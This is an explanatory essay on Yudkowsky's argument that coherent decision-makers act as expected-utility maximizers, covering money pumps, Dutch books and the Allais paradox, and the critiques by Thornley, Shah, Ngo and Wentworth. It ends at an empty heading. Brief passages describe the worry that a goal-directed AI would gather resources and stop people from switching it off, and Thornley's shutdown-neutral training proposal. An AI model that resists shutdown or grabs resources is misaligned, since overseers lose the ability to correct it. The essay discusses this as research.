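# Yudkowsky's "Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities" and its argument for expected utility

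## What the essay argues, from circular preferences to probabilities

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defends expected utility theory, the standard account in economics and philosophy of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. In this theory, a decision-maker assigns each possible outcome a probability and a number for how much it wants that outcome, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted average. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who avoids choices that leave them needlessly worse off will behave as though they did this, even if they have never heard of the theory. People who worry about advanced AI are interested in the argument because it seems to let them draw conclusions about machines that nobody has built yet.

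Yudkowsky opens with a sceptic who asks why an AI would use expected utility. An AI has no reason to care that the formalism is popular with academics and appears in all the textbooks. The sceptic also sees no obvious reason why the best way of reasoning about a messy world should have neat mathematical properties, and asks how anyone could know that an AI they have never seen would reason in probabilities. Appealing to the theory's elegance would not persuade this sceptic, so Yudkowsky looks for a complaint that the agent would have to recognize by its own standards, that it has ended up with less of what it wants and gained nothing in return.

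### Where the argument came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had taken much the same approach ten years earlier. The classic derivations of expected utility, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and by Leonard Savage and others after them, start from axioms, conditions that a rational agent supposedly accepts. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) thought it hard to argue that an AI with a complicated history would obey any particular list of axioms. He found it more convincing to show that an agent that broke them would be worse off by its own standards. So he rebuilt the argument around what he called vulnerabilities, meaning anything that uses up an agent's resources with no benefit from the agent's own perspective. His example was a man who prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley.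 The man keeps driving around the three cities without ending up anywhere he likes better.

In a talk the following March, published as Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, he stated the general result that any agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximized expected utility, with beliefs that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities on new evidence).

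Yudkowsky took over the city example, with credit, and used it in a talk at Stanford in 2016. The transcript, MIRI's *AI Alignment*, has a section with nearly the same title as the later essay and includes the hospital administrator example discussed below. He wrote the essay for Arbital, a website of explanations of mathematics and AI alignment. The discussion forum LessWrong reposted it in 2019, when Arbital was becoming slow and unreliable. The person who arranged the repost explained in the comments there that it was a nontechnical introduction to link to when a conversation turned to utility functions and somebody asked why. Readers have since treated it as more than an introduction. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who saw major problems with the essay, still called it the apparent "canonical reference post on the subject", and LessWrong's topic page *Coherence Arguments* lists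 it first.

### The basic terms

An agent here is anything that makes choices. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a companion page to the essay, defines preference by behaviour. For example, an agent prefers onion pizza to pineapple if it takes the onion when offered a slice of either. A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes.

Uncertainty adds some further structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the case of someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. The acts are taking it and leaving it. The states are rain and no rain, which the person cannot control, and the outcomes are the combinations the person cares about, such as being dry but stuck with an umbrella. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

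EU(act) = p₁ × U(outcome 1) + p₂ × U(outcome 2) + … + pₙ × U(outcome n)

A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in at least one respect the agent cares about and worse in none. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it started with and nothing in return. An agent is coherent if one can describe it as maximizing expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities. Yudkowsky relies throughout on what he calls coherence theorems, which supposedly show that an agent is either coherent or liable to use dominated strategies, but critics dispute whether any such theorem exists.

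### A penny for the same slice of pizza

Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No three numbers can represent these preferences, because the number for onions would have to be higher than itself. But the person may not see this mismatch with the mathematics as a fault in their preferences.

Yudkowsky answers with an example in which the eater, about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza, pays one penny to have pineapple instead. Before the slice arrives, the eater accepts a free swap from pineapple to onion, then another from onion to mushroom. The eater ends up with the original mushroom slice and one penny less, and the same preferences would allow the trades to repeat. Declining every offer would have given the eater the same slice without losing the penny, so the eater has followed a dominated strategy.

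The essay answers two objections in its footnotes. The first is that the preference for pineapple might be too weak to be worth a penny, in which case the reader can substitute a stronger one, such as the preference for not having one's house burn down. The second is that handing over the penny may not be bad, since somebody else now has it. In that case, the penny can stand for the time spent shuffling slices, which is lost to everyone.

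The example rules out circular preferences and very little else. Three toppings can be ranked from best to worst in at least six ways, and every one of them avoids the loss. A ranking also doesn't show how much better one topping is than another, so the scores 3, 2, 1 and the scores 100, 2, 1 represent the same ranking. To get from rankings to quantities, Yudkowsky needs agents who trade some of one good for some of another.

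### Prices for fruit and for lives

Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then 1 orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and finishes with 5 apples and 1 orange. If she had made no trades, she would have 3 more apples and the same number of oranges.

Paying 8 apples for 2 oranges makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to Alice, but selling an orange for 2 apples makes sense only if it is worth at most 2, so no single exchange rate fits both trades. By contrast, someone who gives 4 strawberries for a plum but refuses to give 40 strawberries for an orange and an apple might be consistent. If an orange is worth 2 apples, a plum 0.5 and a strawberry 0.1, the first trade gives up 0.4 apples' worth of fruit for 0.5, and the second would give up 4 for 3. More generally, Yudkowsky claims that if no set of prices is consistent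 with all of Alice's trades, then some rearrangement of them would have left her with more fruit of some kind and no less of any other.

The word "rearrangement" matters because the waste may show only when Alice's trades are compared with others she could have made. Suppose she had stopped after her second trade, with 2 apples and 2 oranges. That is not plainly worse than what she started with, because she has gained an orange. But if she had made a smaller version of her first trade, buying one orange for 4 apples, she would have had 4 apples and 2 oranges. If her two trades were the only ones on offer, and the seller dealt only in pairs of oranges, she could not have done this, and her inconsistent prices would not have caused any avoidable loss.

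The argument also depends on Alice wanting fruit. A commenter on the LessWrong copy noticed that if an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her successive holdings are worth −23, −21, −18 and −17, so every trade is an improvement. Yudkowsky stipulates that apples have some positive value to her, but the commenter's version shows that we can't tell whether a list of trades adds up to a loss without knowing, or assuming, what the trader wants.

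Robert, the hospital administrator, is a harder case because people dislike putting a price on what he buys. In a 2000 experiment on taboo trade-offs, subjects read that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs, and most were angry at him for even considering the question. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and assumes that he values every life equally and doesn't care about money. His options include a dialysis machine that costs $100,000 and saves 3 lives, the liver transplant, which costs $1,000,000 and saves 1, and hygiene training for nurses, which costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100.

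If Robert pays $1,000,000 for the liver and turns down ten such dialysis machines, he saves 1 life when the same money could have saved 30. So if no reshuffling of his budget would save more lives, he must be taking the options that cost less than some amount per life, say $500,000, and refusing those that cost more. He then acts as if a life had one price. That price reflects what each dollar could have done elsewhere, and doesn't imply that dollars matter in themselves.

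The conclusion holds exactly only when the options are small relative to the budget. An option that saves 100,000 lives for $200 million costs only $2,000 per life, but Robert has $100 million and must pass it up. If he has $4 million left and must choose between saving 15 lives for $5 million and 8 lives for $4 million, he saves the 8 at $500,000 each, even though the 15 would have cost about $333,000 each. Neither choice is a mistake, but an observer would not find a perfectly sharp cut-off in cost per life. The example of Alice's oranges in pairs has the same difficulty.

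Robert might not count all lives equally. If he gives up 8 old people to save 2 children, he saves 6 fewer lives, and the rule "save as many lives as possible" no longer describes him. His choices can still be inconsistent, though. If he also makes two trades elsewhere that each give up 1 child to save 2 old people, the combined result is the same number of children alive and 4 fewer old people. Whatever weights he puts on different groups, he needs to stick to them, or he will lose lives that he could have saved without giving up anyone else.

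Once every good has an exchange rate with every other, one can express all their values in a single unit, which is all Yudkowsky means by utility. An apple might be worth 1 unit, an orange 2 and a plum 0.5. The unit is arbitrary, and doubling every number or adding a million to each doesn't change the choices.

### Coins, tickets and the rules of probability

So far Alice and Robert have known what they will get. Suppose someone offers Alice a coin flip in exchange for 1 apple. She gets an orange if the coin lands heads and 3 plums if it lands tails. At the values just given, the orange is worth 2 and the plums are worth 1.5 in total. Both are worth more than an apple, so refusing is a dominated strategy whatever the probability of heads. If heads and tails each have a probability of 0.5, the expected utility of the flip is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75, compared with 1 for keeping the apple.

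But why should the probabilities be 0.5 and 0.5, and why should they obey the usual rules? Yudkowsky wants to show how someone can lose by breaking the textbook rule that the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1. He considers a person who gives heads 0.6 and tails 0.7. This person is offered 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails, in exchange for 1 apple. They accept because they value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, but they will get only 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands.

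Weights that add up to less than 1 cause a similar problem. Someone whose weights for heads, tails and "anything else" total 0.9 will value a certain 1.1 apples at 0.99 apples, and so refuse to give 1 apple for them. In general, if the weights on a complete list of outcomes add up to s, the person values a certain r apples at s × r apples. Unless s is 1, there is some r for which they accept a sure loss or turn down a sure gain.

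In this argument, Yudkowsky assumes that the person already multiplies the value of each outcome by some weight and adds up the results, and he shows only what the weights must be like. The multiplying itself is an important step, and to support it he refers to a result in statistics called the complete class theorem and gives some of the reasoning through the Allais paradox, a well-known pattern in how people choose between gambles.

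The same point about probabilities can be made with bets, in a form that extends to more complicated rules. Suppose a market-maker will buy or sell any number of tickets that pay $1 if a given event happens, at the same price either way. If the prices for "heads" and "not heads" total less than $1, a trader can buy one of each and be certain to collect $1. If they total more, the trader can sell one of each. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

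Now take two events, Q and R, and three kinds of ticket. The Q ticket pays $1 if Q happens. The conditional ticket pays $1 if R happens, but if Q fails to happen the sale is void and the buyer gets the price back. The joint ticket pays $1 if both happen. Someone prices these at $0.60, $0.70 and $0.20. By the ordinary rule, the probability of both events is the probability of Q times the probability of R given Q, so the joint ticket ought to cost 0.60 × 0.70 = $0.42. It is too cheap. A trader sells ten Q tickets and ten conditional tickets and buys ten joint tickets, with these results:

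| Trader's position | Q fails | Q happens, R fails | Both happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells 10 Q tickets at $0.60 | +$6 | $6 − $10 = −$4 | $6 − $10 = −$4 |
| Sells 10 conditional tickets at $0.70 | $0 | +$7 | $7 − $10 = −$3 |
| Buys 10 joint tickets at $0.20 | −$2 | −$2 | $10 − $2 = +$8 |
| Total | +$4 | +$1 | +$1 |

The trader makes $4, $1 or $1, and the person who set the prices loses the same amount whatever happens.

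Yudkowsky leaves the general rule as an exercise. Let x be the price of a Q ticket, y the price of a conditional ticket, and z the price of a joint ticket. If the trader sells y Q tickets and one conditional ticket, and buys one joint ticket, the profit is xy − z in all three cases. At the prices above and ten times these quantities, that is $2.20. If z is greater than xy, the trader reverses every position and makes z − xy. The market-maker avoids a sure loss only if z = xy.

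Yudkowsky concedes that no sensible bookmaker would trade on these terms. Real bookmakers do not buy and sell at the same price, partly because a customer who is keen to bet may know something they don't. Yudkowsky treats the tickets as shorthand for a longer story that assumes only that the agent prefers more apples to fewer, but he does not tell that story in full.

### What the examples establish

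Each conclusion is about how an observer can describe the agent's behaviour. If Robert accepts everything below $500,000 per life and rejects everything above $600,000, with no options in between, then a price of $510,000 and a price of $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He need not have either number in mind. He may find it taboo to think of such a number, and just adjust the budget until he can find no way to save another life. Yudkowsky also says explicitly that he has not shown utility to be a separate thing that people should pursue instead of what they already want.

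The examples also do not show what an agent should want. They do not settle how many apples an orange is worth to Alice, or whether Robert should count a child for more than a pensioner. An agent with monstrous aims can pass every one of these tests if it pursues them without waste.

In the main text, Yudkowsky calls the conclusion about Robert a "coherence theorem", but he retracts the term in a footnote. There he describes his demonstrations as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist" and says a mathematician would not count any of them as a proof. He writes that the real theorems have difficult proofs, and he does not claim to know even 5% of the variants. His confidence comes largely from how many results with different starting points seem to converge on probabilities and utilities, and he thinks no rival framework has comparable support. It is reasonable to find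 this persuasive, but it means the argument rests mostly on theorems that the essay names and does not prove.

The essay closes with a qualified claim about AI. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, and Yudkowsky does not expect any real machine to achieve it. He thinks a sufficiently advanced AI might still waste effort in ways too subtle for people to notice. If they cannot see it going in circles, he argues, it will look to them as though it had probabilities and a utility function. He offers this as an "interim answer" that holds approximately, by default and "barring special cases".

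## Whether avoiding losing trades forces expected utility

The fruit trades and coin bets don't explain why an agent should multiply utilities by probabilities. Yudkowsky admits that he can't reduce the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem to a simple demonstration, so he turns to the experiment behind the Allais paradox.

### The Allais gambles

The experiment, in the slightly adapted form that Yudkowsky uses in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, offers one group of people a choice between 1A and 1B, and a separate group a choice between 2A and 2B:

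- 1A: $1 million for certain
- 1B: a 90% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing
- 2A: a 50% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing
- 2B: a 45% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing

Most of the first group prefer 1A and most of the second prefer 2B. Either preference is fine by itself. Utility need not rise in step with money, and someone might reasonably find that the first million changes their life and the next four add little. The problem is with holding both preferences. Set u($0) = 0, since the zero point is arbitrary. Then:

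1A over 1B: u($1M) > 0.9 × u($5M)

2B over 2A: 0.45 × u($5M) > 0.5 × u($1M)

Doubling both sides of the second line gives 0.9 × u($5M) > u($1M), which contradicts the first. An expected utility maximizer should choose 1B and 2B if the extra $4 million is worth more than one-ninth as much to them as the first million, and 1A and 2A if it is worth less.

The popular preferences violate Independence, which requires that a preference between two gambles stay the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with a third. Here the third gamble always pays nothing. If a coin flip gives someone nothing on heads and 1A on tails, they have a 50% chance of $1 million, which is 2A. Replacing 1A with 1B gives 2B.

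Yudkowsky uses a switch to show how the violation can lose a player money. The switch starts at A, and in one minute he will flip a coin. On heads the player gets nothing, and on tails they play 1A or 1B, depending on the switch. Before the flip, leaving the switch at A amounts to playing 2A. The player prefers 2B, so they pay a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, they face 1B but prefer 1A, so they pay another penny to move the switch back. They have then spent two cents, and the switch is where it started. If the coin lands heads, they lose only one cent, but they would still have done better to leave the switch alone.

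One might defend the player by saying that certainty feels good, or that winning nothing hurts more after turning down a sure million. Yudkowsky accepts that such feelings can matter and that they don't fit the formalism, but he doubts that a minute of comfort is worth giving up a likely $5 million. We can also remove the feelings from the case by supposing that the money goes to a charity and the player never learns the result. Then there is no disappointment to avoid, and anyone who still chooses 1A and 2B violates Independence.

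### Agents that plan ahead

The player in the switch story doesn't think ahead. A player who foresees moving the switch back after tails knows that the first penny will buy nothing, so they keep it. This protects them from Yudkowsky's trick, but they still waste a penny if the trick changes slightly. Suppose they can pay another penny before the coin flip to glue the switch in place. They want 2B and don't trust their later self, so they pay one penny to move the switch and one to glue it. They could have had the same gamble for one penny by moving the switch and leaving it alone.

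A different kind of player pays one penny for 2B, sees the coin land tails, and refuses to switch back because they have already settled on a plan. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen developed a theory of it in 1990. The resolute player violates Independence, but they have paid a penny for something they wanted and have not followed a dominated strategy.

The economist Peter Hammond showed in 1988 that an agent must satisfy Independence if it always carries out its plans and, at each point, chooses by looking only at what can still happen. The resolute player meets the first condition but not the second, because their choice after tails still depends on the heads branch, which can no longer happen. This player is a counterexample to Yudkowsky's claim that failing to fit expected utility always corresponds to using dominated strategies, so the switch trick supports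 a narrower conclusion than he draws from it.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* defends the conditions behind expected utility, objects to resolute choice because it can require people to act against their own preferences at the moment of choice. The player above does this by sticking with 1B after tails despite wanting 1A. This seems a fair complaint about how a person ought to choose, but I am less sure of it as a prediction about machines. An AI that computes a whole plan and then executes it is safe from the switch trick, whether or not choosing that way is rational.

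### What the theorems assume

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the usually cited theorems behind the switch trick. He concluded that none of them shows what Yudkowsky and others need, namely that an agent either fits expected utility or is liable to use dominated strategies.

Some of the theorems use three conditions besides Independence. Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if the agent considers X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, it considers X at least as good as Z. Continuity rules out infinitely large differences in value. If the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must consider some gamble between X and Z better than Y, and another worse.

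| Result | What it assumes | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem | Known probabilities, and preferences that satisfy all four conditions | The agent maximizes expected utility for some utility function |
| Savage's theorem | A similar list of conditions on preferences, without known probabilities | The agent maximizes expected utility for some utility function and some probabilities |
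| Cox's theorem | Certain conditions on degrees of belief | Degrees of belief have the structure of probabilities |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets in line with its degrees of belief | If those beliefs break the rules of probability, some set of bets guarantees a loss |
| Wald's complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences | A policy avoids being dominated only if it maximizes expected utility for some probabilities |

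The first two results have the right conclusion, but they start from conditions on preferences and don't mention losses. Cox's theorem concerns only beliefs. The Dutch book arguments involve losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences.

Wald's theorem comes closest to what Yudkowsky needs. Suppose an agent can follow one of three policies, which score 4, 0 and 1.5 if the day is sunny and 0, 4 and 1.5 if it rains. Neither of the first two beats the third in both kinds of weather, but flipping a coin between them gives an average of 2 in either case, which dominates the third. If the third policy scored 3 in both cases instead, nothing would dominate it, and it would have the highest expected score for an agent that thought sun and rain equally likely. In general, every undominated policy has the highest expected score for some set of probabilities.

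This reasoning requires numerical scores, which an agent has only if it can compare all the outcomes. It also assumes that a coin flip between two scores is worth their average. Someone with the Allais preferences would not accept that assumption, so using the theorem to persuade them assumes part of what is in dispute.

John Wentworth's review had defended the essay against earlier critics. He complained that people who had heard only of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem kept attacking that theorem, which Yudkowsky never mentions. Wentworth thought the important results were Wald's and Savage's, which derive an agent's probabilities instead of taking them as given. This is a good answer to critics who object to assuming probabilities, but it doesn't help with Completeness, which both Wald and Savage assume.

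Wentworth also had doubts, because an idealized financial market wastes no resources yet generally doesn't behave like a single expected utility maximizer. He thought the argument from conditional bets gave only weak support for any particular way of revising beliefs given new information. He suspected that the real coherence theorem was still undiscovered and would describe a market of agents with different utility functions.

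### Gaps in an agent's preferences

Thornley argues that an agent can violate Completeness even if it always has to choose, because it can lack a preference in two different ways. The first is indifference. Someone choosing between two pots of $10 is indifferent, and would prefer either pot if it had an extra dollar. The second is a preferential gap, a lack of preference that remains when one of the options is slightly improved. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album might have no preference, and still have none if the egg came with an extra dollar. No utility function can represent this, because if the egg and the album had the same utility, the egg with a dollar would have a higher utility than the album.

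Someone may be able to exploit this gap. The agent has the egg (A) and can swap it for the album (B). If it does, it can then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar (A−). It has no preference against either swap, so it might make both and end up a dollar poorer. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this money pump in 1997, and Gustafsson discusses it in his book.

But the agent's preferences don't require it to make both swaps. Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps in its preferences could follow a policy of never choosing an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. Having given up A, the agent refuses A− and keeps the album. It loses nothing by its own standards, because it doesn't prefer A− to the album.

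Thornley also argues that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what trades are coming, and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the policy rules out one option because it is worse than A, and the only other option is worse still. Both options are then worse than A, so an agent that saw this coming would have kept A.

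The policy needs some changes. A commenter imagined an agent that turns down X for a promising gamble, loses, and is then offered something slightly worse than X but better than what it has. The policy would require the agent to refuse, which would be absurd, and Thornley agreed that it should apply only if no uncertainty has been resolved in the meantime. The policy also considers only options the agent has already turned down, so an agent that can swap A for B and then B for A plus a dollar might keep A and miss the dollar. To avoid this, the agent has to compare whole plans from the start and reject any plan that is worse than another it could follow.

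An agent with gaps can always do this when it has a finite number of plans and its strict preferences are transitive, because at least one plan will be no worse than any other. If it also satisfies Independence, it will never regret the plan partway through, because any later improvement would have made the whole plan better from the start, and the agent would have chosen the improved plan instead. So, unlike the resolute player in the Allais case, it doesn't have to act against a present preference to avoid a loss.

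Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences are supposed to compel every choice that leads to the loss. It relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent. If so, having given up A can't make it irrational to take A− over B, so the mistake must be giving up A. Thornley points out that a prediction about AI instead needs the premise that advanced AI systems will in fact ignore options they have passed up. He sees little reason to expect this, since remembering those options protects the systems from loss. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three conditions all assume Completeness, so they don't apply to an agent with gaps in its preferences either.

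### Replies to Thornley

Several readers objected to Thornley's title, arguing that von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is obviously a theorem about some kind of coherence. Thornley was happy for them to use the term as they liked, but maintained that no theorem establishes what the argument about AI requires.

Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would complete the agent's preferences himself, by swapping any two goods it had no preference between in whichever direction helped drain its money. He assumed the agent wouldn't object. The policy above answers this, because the agent objects to the last swap. Yudkowsky then asked for an example of a powerful, incoherent and undominated agent. He compared Thornley's position to pointing at a rock and saying the theorem doesn't apply to it because it has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be treated as indifferent between everything,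 which makes its preferences complete.

Thornley gave a more useful answer in the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *There are no coherence theorems*, describing how an observer could detect a gap. If an agent chooses A over B and later accepts B in exchange for A, it seems to have no strict preference between them. If it then refuses to trade B for A plus a dollar, it can't be indifferent, as long as the observer knows that it prefers more money. So gaps can affect behaviour, although the test depends on knowing something about what the agent wants.

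Another reply is that following the policy gradually fills the gaps in the agent's preferences. Once the agent has given up A for B, it must act as if it prefers B to A−. Thornley agrees that an agent with a wide enough range of past choices would have to act as if its preferences were complete, but he adds that an agent might take a very long time to reach that point, or never reach it. Giving up A for B also leaves many other comparisons unsettled, such as the one between B and A plus a dollar.

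Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, agreed with Thornley that if an agent's preferences are complete and transitive, Wald's theorem implies that the agent either fits expected utility or is liable to use dominated strategies. Shah thought that leaving out this condition was a harmless mistake. Thornley thinks it matters, because Completeness and Transitivity are a large part of what the argument was meant to establish. Thornley seems right about the logic, but Shah's version is still a substantial result for anyone who has other reasons to expect complete preferences.

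Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell tried to give such a reason in June 2023. They pictured an agent with gaps as a committee whose members can each veto a trade, and argued that the members would do better by making deals. Suppose there are two members and two equally likely offers. One offer is worth 3 to the first member and leaves the second worse off by 1, and the other does the reverse. If each member vetoes the offer that hurts it, neither gains anything. If they agree in advance to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 1. From then on, the committee behaves as though it had a fixed rate of exchange between its members' interests.

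So an agent with gaps in its preferences can have good reason to commit itself, but an agent that compares whole plans would make the same commitment without first completing its preferences. The deal also settles only some of the gaps. The second member would have no reason to agree to the deal if the first offer were the only one likely to come.

Wentworth also suspected that Thornley's examples worked because they involved so few trades, and that in a larger world an agent would be at more risk from gaps in its preferences. Thornley replied that size makes no difference to the argument. If the agent knows that a better option is available, it can avoid choosing a worse one. If it doesn't know, any loss comes from its ignorance, and complete preferences would not have prevented it. For example, an agent with complete preferences still loses out if it passes up A in the hope of a better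 version and then finds only worse ones.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that agents know what trades are coming. Thornley said in the comments that he had become less convinced this assumption was reasonable when predicting advanced AI. His example was an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a preferential gap between A and C. It might choose C over A, then pay a penny to move up to B and another to move up to A. If it foresaw these trades it would take A at once, but otherwise it could lose two cents. Thornley conceded that this may give us some reason to expect transitive preferences.

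Thornley wants to train AI systems to have preferential gaps between being shut down sooner and being shut down later. He hopes such a system would not use resources to prevent or hasten its own shutdown, even if either outcome became slightly better or worse.

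## Whether having a utility function means having goals

If Thornley's objections fail and an advanced AI turns out to be coherent, some utility function describes everything it does. People who find this alarming usually have in mind something more specific, an AI that is goal-directed in the informal sense that it acts to bring about certain future outcomes. Such an AI might gather resources and stop people from switching it off, because both would help with almost any outcome it was pursuing.

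Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, denied that having a utility function makes an AI goal-directed. He was answering an argument that readers drew from Yudkowsky's essay and talks, which is roughly this: a superintelligent AI will look to us like an expected utility maximizer, expected utility maximizers are dangerous, and so a superintelligent AI will be dangerous unless someone finds a clever way to prevent this. Shah accepted that a superintelligent AI will look like an expected utility maximizer, but argued that we can't infer anything from this about how it will behave.

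### A utility function for any behaviour

Let h be the history so far, meaning everything the agent has observed and done, and let a be an action it might take next. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. For any policy whatsoever, Shah defines

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, which is the most that anything can collect.

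One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. Suppose it twitches left, then right, then right, whatever has happened before. We can define a utility function U that gives any sequence of three twitches one point for each twitch that matches the robot's. The robot's own sequence scores 3 and every other sequence scores less, so the robot maximizes U. If it twitched in a different order, it would maximize a different utility function defined in the same way.

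Shah also describes an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A", and an agent that follows a table assigning a random action to every history. Neither seems to be trying to achieve anything, and there is no particular way to exploit either.

Shah noted that the construction was not new. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had used a version of it for a more hopeful purpose, to show that if an AI can behave as its user intends at all, then some reward function would make it do so. Their trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far is in the set of acceptable histories. They added that such a function might not be learnable from a reasonable amount of data.

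In the comments on Shah's post, one of that paper's authors pointed out that Shah's formula needs a correction when an episode can end early. Suppose the robot's first twitch to the left breaks it. Following its policy then scores 1 point, while twitching right three times scores 0 for the first step and 1 for each of the other two, so the policy no longer maximizes U. The fix is to give 0 points for the first step that departs from the policy and for every step after it, so that twitching right three times scores 0. Shah agreed and said he had assumed that episodes never end.

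Someone who sees only what an agent does sees one history, and can always rank it above the histories that didn't happen. This doesn't conflict with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which has conditions that an agent can violate, because most of those conditions concern gambles.

Shah later also argued that if advanced AI is dangerous, it should still be dangerous in a universe without chance, where the AI could predict everything perfectly. In that universe the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences, and it would be strange if we could infer a threat to humanity from transitivity. He thinks of the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. Listing an agent's choices between ten outcomes takes 45 entries, one for each pair, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten outcomes is enough. If the choices also include gambles over those outcomes, there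 are infinitely many pairs, but ten numbers are still enough. The danger depends on which outcomes get the high numbers, and the theorem doesn't restrict that.

### What Shah leaves open

Shah concludes that coherence alone doesn't show that an AI has goals. He thinks several familiar worries about expected utility maximizers are really worries about goal-directed agents. Omohundro's argument that AI systems will acquire resources and protect their utility functions, for example, assumes by definition that the systems have goals. The warning that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic also makes more sense when applied to a slightly wrong goal. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to all others, and a designer accidentally gives 1 to a history in which Shah stubs his toe. The function is slightly wrong, but the only harm is a stubbed toe.

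Several readers thought Shah was claiming more than this. One suggested that the twitching robot might seize resources to make sure it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a robot trying to maximize its twitching would be a threat, but his robot is just a random number generator wired to some motors. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behaviour assigns higher utility to breaking down at that moment than to continuing.

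A more natural objection is that the robot is stupid, while the argument was about superintelligence. Shah replies that an agent could in principle have an excellent model of the world, and know how to bring about many different outcomes, without using any of this knowledge to choose its actions. He admits that nobody would build such an agent, but his point is that the argument has to rely on some fact like this about the people who build AI. He also expects that an AI with a utility function written explicitly into it would usually have goals, since the function would have to be fairly simple. In later comments he said that he did worry about goal-directed AI, and that he had come to think it more likely as deep reinforcement learning (training neural networks by reward) looked more likely to produce powerful systems.

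### World-states and world-histories

Yudkowsky thought that some behaviour was incoherent, since his essay begins with people who have circular preferences. So Shah's construction must rely on a broader sense of "outcome" than Yudkowsky's. In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Richard Ngo (2019), another AI safety researcher, examines what the word would have to mean. He observes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions apply to preferences at a single moment, over hypothetical choices between outcomes of which only one can occur. Yudkowsky's prediction is about what people will see an agent do over time, so connecting the two requires a definition of "outcome".

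Ngo considers defining utility over world-states, which are snapshots of the world at one moment, or over world-histories, which are whole courses of events from beginning to end. He tests both on the familiar example of an agent that pays $50 a leg to go from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, and back to San Francisco. If the agent cares only about world-states, and could have stayed put in any of the cities, this looks incoherent. But if it cares about world-histories, it may simply like round trips and think this one worth $150. When utility is defined over world-histories, no series of choices can be incoherent, because some utility function always gives the top score to the histories that contain those choices.

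No coherence theorem requires the obvious fix of defining utility only over world-states, and Ngo argues that this restriction would exclude ordinary aims. An author might want to write a book that at least one person will read every year for the next thousand years. In the final year, there may be no record of whether anyone read it in year 412, or the record may be forged, so no snapshot of the world contains enough information to tell whether the author succeeded. Shah gave Ngo another example, a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Moral rules about how to act, as opposed to what to bring about, also seem to concern histories more than states.

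One could reply that the laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the present does determine the past. Ngo doesn't think predictions about AI should depend on physics at that level. The reply also wouldn't help, because if every state encodes its history, a utility function over states can reward any history at all.

Restricting utility to world-states doesn't even reliably show that the traveller is inconsistent. After the round trip the agent is slightly older and remembers two other cities. It has never been in exactly this state before, so its choices never strictly contradict one another. People ignore such details when they judge each other. If someone refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call them inconsistent, even though they now remember refusing the first offer. But no theorem prevents an agent from caring enormously about that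 memory, or about how the leaves were rustling. Philosophers call this way of splitting outcomes fine individuation. Some had already concluded that behaviour alone can never prove that someone has circular preferences, and that the only way to find out is to ask people whether they saw the options as different.

Ngo later noticed other ways for an agent to count as coherent. An agent that is indifferent between all world-states is coherent whatever it does, and one with sufficiently strange initial beliefs can justify almost any finite series of choices. One can rule these out by requiring reasonable beliefs and not too much indifference, and by sorting outcomes according to the features that people care about. The prediction then rests on judgements about what is reasonable and important rather than on a theorem. Ngo would drop formal coherence as a predictor of real behaviour and talk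 instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He has since added a note to his post saying that he is no longer confident the two definitions are useful, though he stands by the post's overall argument.

### Replies to Shah

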